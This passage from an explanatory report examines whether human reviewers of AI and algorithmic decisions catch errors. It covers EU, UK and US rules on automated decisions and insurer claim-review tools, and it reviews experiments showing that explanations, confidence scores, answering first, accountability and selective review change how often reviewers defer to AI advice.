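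The experiment is not a full test of Article 14, because nobody instructed the professionals to prevent discrimination and their pay rewarded them for picking the best performers. An overseer with clear instructions and feedback might do better. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals asked for more guidance on when to override. They generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so an employer that wants its reviewers to correct discrimination will have to tell them to.

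### When a score counts as the decision

The AI Act sets rules for systems, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives rights to the people those systems affect. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person consents.

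In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign every loan refusal and saying that a human made the decision. The case involved the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated credit scores, while lenders decided whether to grant loans. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, the court looked at the whole process. If the lender's decision draws strongly on the score, producing the score can itself be an automated decision, even though someone at the lender has the power to decide otherwise.

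Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The company's reviewer might be well trained, aware of automation bias and free to override the score, yet follow it in nearly every case.

The court's test is how much the score influences the decision, not whether review improves it. A lender that sensibly follows an accurate score and one that blindly follows a bad score could both be making automated decisions. A high rate of agreement would not prove strong influence, because reviewers might have reached the same decisions without the score. Withholding the score in a random sample of cases would provide better evidence.

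### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with a more permissive rule. Under the new rule, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The government can define by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

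Since 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, organisations have been allowed to make many significant decisions without human involvement. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, published draft guidance for consultation in March 2026. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. According to a summary published by the legal directory Chambers, the test for human review is active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it.

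Employers don't seem to meet that standard consistently. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the regulator examined recruitment tools at more than 30 employers and found that the employers often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The 2025 Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an analyst could have changed it but never looked at it. For everyone else, the word "meaningful" should rule this out, but the Act sets no minimum number of errors that a person has to catch and does not require anyone to count them.

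### Doctors who sign insurers' denials

Disputes over health insurance in the United States have raised the same question about signatures. In 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system the insurer Cigna used to check whether the treatment on a claim matched the patient's diagnosis. When they did not match, company doctors could reject claims in batches, within seconds and without opening the patients' files. Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures. It also said the system does not deny anyone care because the check happens after treatment, but a rejected claim can still leave the patient with the bill.

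If that report is accurate, the doctors' signatures were a rubber stamp. PxDx may have applied Cigna's rules correctly in most cases, but doctors can't find the cases where it didn't if they never open the files.

A second dispute concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used these estimates to end care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and does not make coverage decisions. Patients also sued Cigna over PxDx. In 2025, federal judges allowed parts of both cases to go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true.

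The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth cite the large share of denials that were reversed on appeal. That is a reason to investigate, but it is not the tool's error rate, because few patients appeal. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, 100 patients appeal and 80 win. The reversal rate is 80%, but only 80 denials, or 0.8% of the total, are known to be wrong. The error rate among the 9,900 denials that weren't appealed is unknown and could be close to zero or close to 100%.

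Patients who appeal are a selected group. They may have unusually strong cases, or a doctor willing to help with the paperwork. The sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, even when their denials are wrong. Some reversals also depend on records that the first reviewer did not have. To estimate the overall error rate, the insurer would have to re-examine a random sample of the unappealed denials. If 40 out of 400 sampled denials were wrong, about 990 of the 9,900 unappealed denials probably were too. Adding the 80 successful appeals gives an error rate of about 11%.

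Several states have responded by requiring a clinician to make the decision. That requirement would change little if a signature were enough to meet it, since Cigna's doctors were already signing. California's law also requires the clinician to consider the patient's own medical history, and Arizona's requires an insurer's medical director to use independent judgment instead of relying solely on a recommendation. These two requirements are better, but a state can enforce them only if it can see which records the clinician opened and for how long.

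Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, is trying a similar arrangement. Under its WISeR model, which began in some states in 2026, technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, but only a human clinician may refuse one. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, so a clinician who overrides a recommended refusal costs the company money. Medicare should therefore re-examine a random sample of refusals itself.

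### Can a duty to review do harm?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. People often fail to correct an algorithm's mistakes, so the rules protect the public less than intended. The rules also make a flawed system look acceptable, because an agency can answer complaints about its accuracy by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The agency can then adopt a system it could not otherwise have defended.

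Under the UK rules, if a regulator accepts an employer's reviewer as meaningful human involvement, the decision no longer counts as solely automated, and the applicant loses the specific right to contest it. A reviewer who looks diligent but catches almost nothing could therefore leave the applicant worse off than openly automated rejection would. The AI Act has a similar weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that some systems escape the high-risk category because they only support a human's assessment, although automation bias could give them much more influence than that. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for this exemption.

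There is good evidence that reviewers often miss errors, but less evidence that having reviewers keeps bad systems in use. Poland's government, for example, scrapped its profiling of unemployed people even though counsellors could change the profiles.

The reviewer may also take the blame for the system's mistakes. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest operator absorbs the damage and protects the system's makers, much as part of a car crumples in a crash. A rule that requires a competent person with authority to override the system also identifies someone to discipline after a mistake. Disciplining reviewers is unfair if they had only a few seconds per case, or if nothing on the screen could have revealed the error. The British inquiry into the Patriot shootdown avoided this problem by examining much more than the crew's decision to fire.

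The best reply to Green is that removing the reviewer leaves the flawed system in place. If Allegheny County had followed its faulty scores automatically, it would have missed families that hotline staff chose to investigate. A person can also listen to an applicant's explanation and record a reason that someone else can challenge.

This reply works only where reviewers do catch errors. It would not justify the review in the CORA experiment, where physicians added more mistakes than they avoided. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it as a safeguard. That would preserve review in places like Allegheny, if the evidence held up, and prevent an agency from defending a bad system with an untested reviewer. It would also help protect reviewers from unfair blame, because an agency that had measured a 14% catch rate would already know that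 its reviewers miss most errors.

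## Which changes help reviewers catch errors

An organisation whose reviewers catch only 14% of errors can change what they see, when they see it, or which cases they get. Some popular changes mostly make people agree with the aid more often, whether it is right or wrong.

### People and AI together, on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

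| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.23 worse |
| Choosing between fixed options | 0.27 worse |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 better (could be chance) |
| AI better than people | 0.54 worse |
| People better than AI | 0.46 better |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so the results mostly show what happens when people review an AI's advice. When the AI performed better than the person, reviewing its advice led to worse results on average than following it automatically.

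Three of the experiments shared a design, a pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy when working alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

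Explanations and confidence displays made no significant difference on average, though they may help in some settings and do harm in others.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less from AI than other participants did. This calls for caution because much of the evidence on improving review comes from online participants rather than working professionals.

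### Explanations that make advice more convincing

Explanations help reviewers catch errors only if they are less convincing when the advice is wrong. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and its explanations sound convincing for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise a reviewer's confidence in the answer only from 80% to about 81%. A reviewer who takes fluent prose as strong evidence will become much more confident than that, whether the answer is right or wrong.

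*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 100 people in each group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. Those who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. When the words that had most influenced the AI were also highlighted, accuracy was 88%. The highlights raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

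Explanations written by language models have had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online volunteers to predict whether people earned above a certain income or whether students passed a course. Volunteers who read a neutrally worded explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, but their own predictions were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

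The best field evidence comes from Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. They worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social projects, on the first screening of 48 real entries to a health competition. The 228 screeners included 72 experts, who were the programme's staff, sponsors and regular reviewers. Each screener had two and a half minutes per entry. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the entry, and others saw both the recommendation and GPT-4's written reasons for it.

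Screeners agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time when they couldn't see its recommendation, 73% when they could, and 75% when they also saw its reasons. The reasons mattered most when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on a matter of judgment instead of fact. Screeners rejected 24% of these entries without seeing the recommendation, 44% after seeing it, and about 56% after also reading the reasons. Experts were no more resistant to GPT-4's influence than other screeners.

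The extra agreement did not produce better choices. By outside judges' ratings, screeners who saw only recommendations selected better entries than those who also saw reasons. Later versions of the paper differ on whether the group with reasons chose better than people working alone. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that it did. The newest version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), reports that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. According to Wright, the reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

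Doctors may resist wrong advice better than the public does. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes research on diagnosing skin cancer in which clinicians were more likely than non-experts to catch the AI's errors.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether checking an explanation is worth the effort. A simple version of this idea is that a reviewer checks when

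*e* × *f* × *v* > *c*,

where *e* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *f* the chance that checking would reveal the error, *v* the value to the reviewer of correcting it, and *c* the cost of checking. If the aid is wrong 10% of the time, checking reveals half its errors and a correction is worth $1, a check is worth five cents. If the aid is wrong only 1% of the time, a check is worth half a cent. An explanation that leaves *c* unchanged gives the reviewer no new reason to check.

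In five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions.

The task also mattered in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The study tested several kinds of support on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the American law school entrance test, with 20 people in each group. The AI was right on 60% of the items. In the table, "corrected wrong advice" means that the person rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

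| Task and support | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, AI's probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

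On the logic questions, the language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, and the people who saw them were the only group to beat the AI. A plausible reason, given in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), is that readers can check a claim about an argument against the passage on the page, but have to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. The experts' explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, were at most two sentences long, so they may have given people less to check.

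These results are suggestive at best. The differences in correcting wrong advice on the puzzles could be due to chance (p = 0.055), and the explanations and the probabilities came from different AI models. For the logic questions, the paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one is probably a copying mistake. SmarterArticles adds that the participants came from university mailing lists.

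### Displaying confidence

Unlike the aid's average accuracy, a confidence figure for each recommendation can help reviewers decide which ones to doubt, but the figure has to be accurate. Suppose an admissions officer working alone is right about 75% of applicants, and the model shows 90% confidence in its forecasts for 100 of them. If the model is right about 90, the officer should accept its forecasts. If it is right about only 60, accepting them leads to 15 fewer correct decisions than the officer would make alone.

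Many AI models produce misleading confidence scores. Bansal and colleagues found that their model's raw scores were poor estimates of its accuracy, so before showing the scores to anyone, they corrected them using reviews held back from the training data. Every group that worked with the AI saw the corrected scores, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from them.

Other tests have had mixed results. Marusich and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions when they saw information about a model's uncertainty than when they saw only its prediction. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, people corrected the most errors on the puzzles when they saw probabilities, but on the logic questions they did no better than the answer-only group. The puzzle probabilities were uncorrected, according to SmarterArticles. In the ChatGPT-5.1 trial,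 physicians gained 7.6 points from seeing a confidence rating together with the model's average accuracy.

An organisation that shows reviewers an aid's confidence figures has to keep comparing them with results, because the figures can become wrong when the cases change. Even accurate figures may make reviewers less careful with cases marked as safe, as may have happened when radiologists missed cancers that the AI had also missed.

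### Answering before seeing the advice

Reviewers who must give their own answer before seeing the aid's will notice when the two differ. This is an example of *cognitive forcing*, the psychological term for designs that make people think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which such designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. However, people tended to like and trust a system less when they did better with it. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so the designs may do least for reviewers inclined to accept the aid's answer without thinking.

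Answering first can also make people cling to their mistakes. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, although they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate (48.8%). When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, the odds that they switched to the AI's answer were about 42% lower for each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale.

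The kidney specialists who saw GPT-5's suggestions after answering also often kept a wrong diagnosis when the model's was right. Asking reviewers to answer first therefore makes most sense when they are about as accurate as the aid or have information it lacks. It also takes time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task before getting any help.

A lighter alternative is a permanent reminder that the AI can be wrong. Marusich and colleagues summarise a 2025 comparison by Bo, Wan and Anderson, in which such reminders tended to help people rely on a language model more appropriately. Other methods reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions.

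### Accountability for accuracy

If reviewers lose nothing by approving a wrong recommendation, they have little reason to look for errors. Paying them for accuracy, or asking them to justify their decisions, raises *v* in the formula above. Money was one of the factors that changed over-reliance in the maze studies.

Being more careful does not help people who have no way to find the right answer. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments that used six questions about small details in films, chosen because the AI nearly always got them wrong. People working alone answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with access to the AI answered 9.2% correctly. Participants could decline to answer, and in the first experiment those without AI did so on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those with it. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong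 ones made people more cautious, but did not remove the effect of the bad advice.

Small payments in an experiment also differ from answering to a manager. The closest evidence from working professionals comes from Penda's clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians left fewer alerts unresolved after coaching and comparisons with colleagues. Faster software may explain part of the change.

Reviewers' decisions also depend on what they are held accountable for. If an agency requires written reasons only for overrides, as Allegheny County did for its mandatory flags, approving becomes easier than overriding. If it penalises only missed errors, reviewers can protect themselves by overriding too often. To improve decisions, the agency has to check a sample of both acceptances and overrides and hold reviewers responsible for mistakes in either.

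### Training on the aid's mistakes

In the ChatGPT-4o trial, general training about AI was not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. The case for showing reviewers real mistakes is stronger, because it can teach them where the aid tends to fail.

Suppose an admissions model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of those mistakes are among the 100 foreign applicants. An officer who is right 75% of the time without the model, and knows only that the model is 90% accurate, should accept every forecast. An officer who has learned that the model is often wrong about foreign applicants can judge them without it and get 75 right instead of 60. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%, even though the officer is no better at assessing applicants.

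There is little direct evidence that such training works. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each answer whether it was right. On book reviews, where most people could recognise the AI's mistakes unaided, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, whereas on beer reviews they reduced it. The researchers suggest that people who saw obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less. However, they proposed this after seeing the results, and the book reviews differed from the other tasks in more than how obvious the mistakes were.

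Training also takes reviewers away from their work. A course that shows only errors could produce the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, so trainers should include correct recommendations and tell reviewers how common each kind of error is.

### Sending people the cases where they add most

An organisation that knows where the aid fails can build that knowledge into software instead of relying on each reviewer to remember it. The software can use *selective review*, which means sending people only some of the cases and letting the aid decide the rest. A sensible rule is to send a case to a reviewer when the reviewer is more likely than the aid to get it right, by a margin large enough to justify the reviewer's time. The aid's low confidence is only a rough guide to which cases to send, because a case that is hard for the aid may be just as hard for the reviewer.

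With the beer reviews, this idea could have halved people's work without lowering overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on eight of the 50 reviews, and seven of those mistakes were among the 25 on which it was least confident. If it had decided the other 25 alone, it would have got 24 right. If people had judged the less certain half with their usual 82% accuracy, they would have got 20.5 right on average. The total would have been 44.5 out of 50, or 89%, the same as for people who looked at every review with the AI's help.

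Cohen and colleagues made a similar calculation for their puzzles, using answers they had already collected; nobody worked under the rule they tested. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its probability was far enough above that of the next-best option, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the participants' 60.5%. The whole gain came from preventing people from rejecting right answers. The share of wrong answers corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, so a manager who tracked only that share would have thought the rule made review worse.

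Selective review is weakest when the aid is confidently wrong, because nobody sees those cases. Suppose the brewers start using new slang, and the confident half now contains five of the AI's eight mistakes instead of one. The AI gets 20 of those 25 reviews right. People still get 20.5 of the other 25, where the AI alone would have got 22. The total falls to 40.5 out of 50, or 81%, below the 84% the AI would have achieved alone. To notice this, the organisation also has to send people a random sample of the confident cases.

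Researchers have rarely tested dividing the work between people and AI in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that did so, and their results were too uncertain to show a benefit. In the 2026 update, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The best calculations for professionals come from the study that split X-rays between AI and radiologists. The same approach could replace many of the permission prompts programmers see.

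### Adding a person to make advice acceptable

An organisation may also keep a reviewer because people are more willing to use an aid that someone can correct. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this online with 292 people. Participants chose between an algorithm's prediction and one from an equally accurate person. Some had to accept the prediction, and others could adjust it.

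In Sele and Chugunova's study, participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting them adjust its prediction raised that share by seven percentage points but made the final decisions less accurate. Participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate, which is where a correction would have helped most.

The extra uptake can still outweigh some lost accuracy if the aid is more accurate than people working without it. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and people who refuse to use it are right 80% of the time. If 66% of people use it when they can't adjust its advice, overall accuracy is 86.6%. If letting people adjust the advice raises uptake to 73%, overall accuracy improves as long as the adjusted advice is right more than about 89% of the time, one percentage point below the aid's own accuracy.

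An organisation would have to measure both effects in its own work. Sele and Chugunova expect the balance between them to depend on how reliable the aid is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether the reviewer can see and understand the information behind the recommendation.
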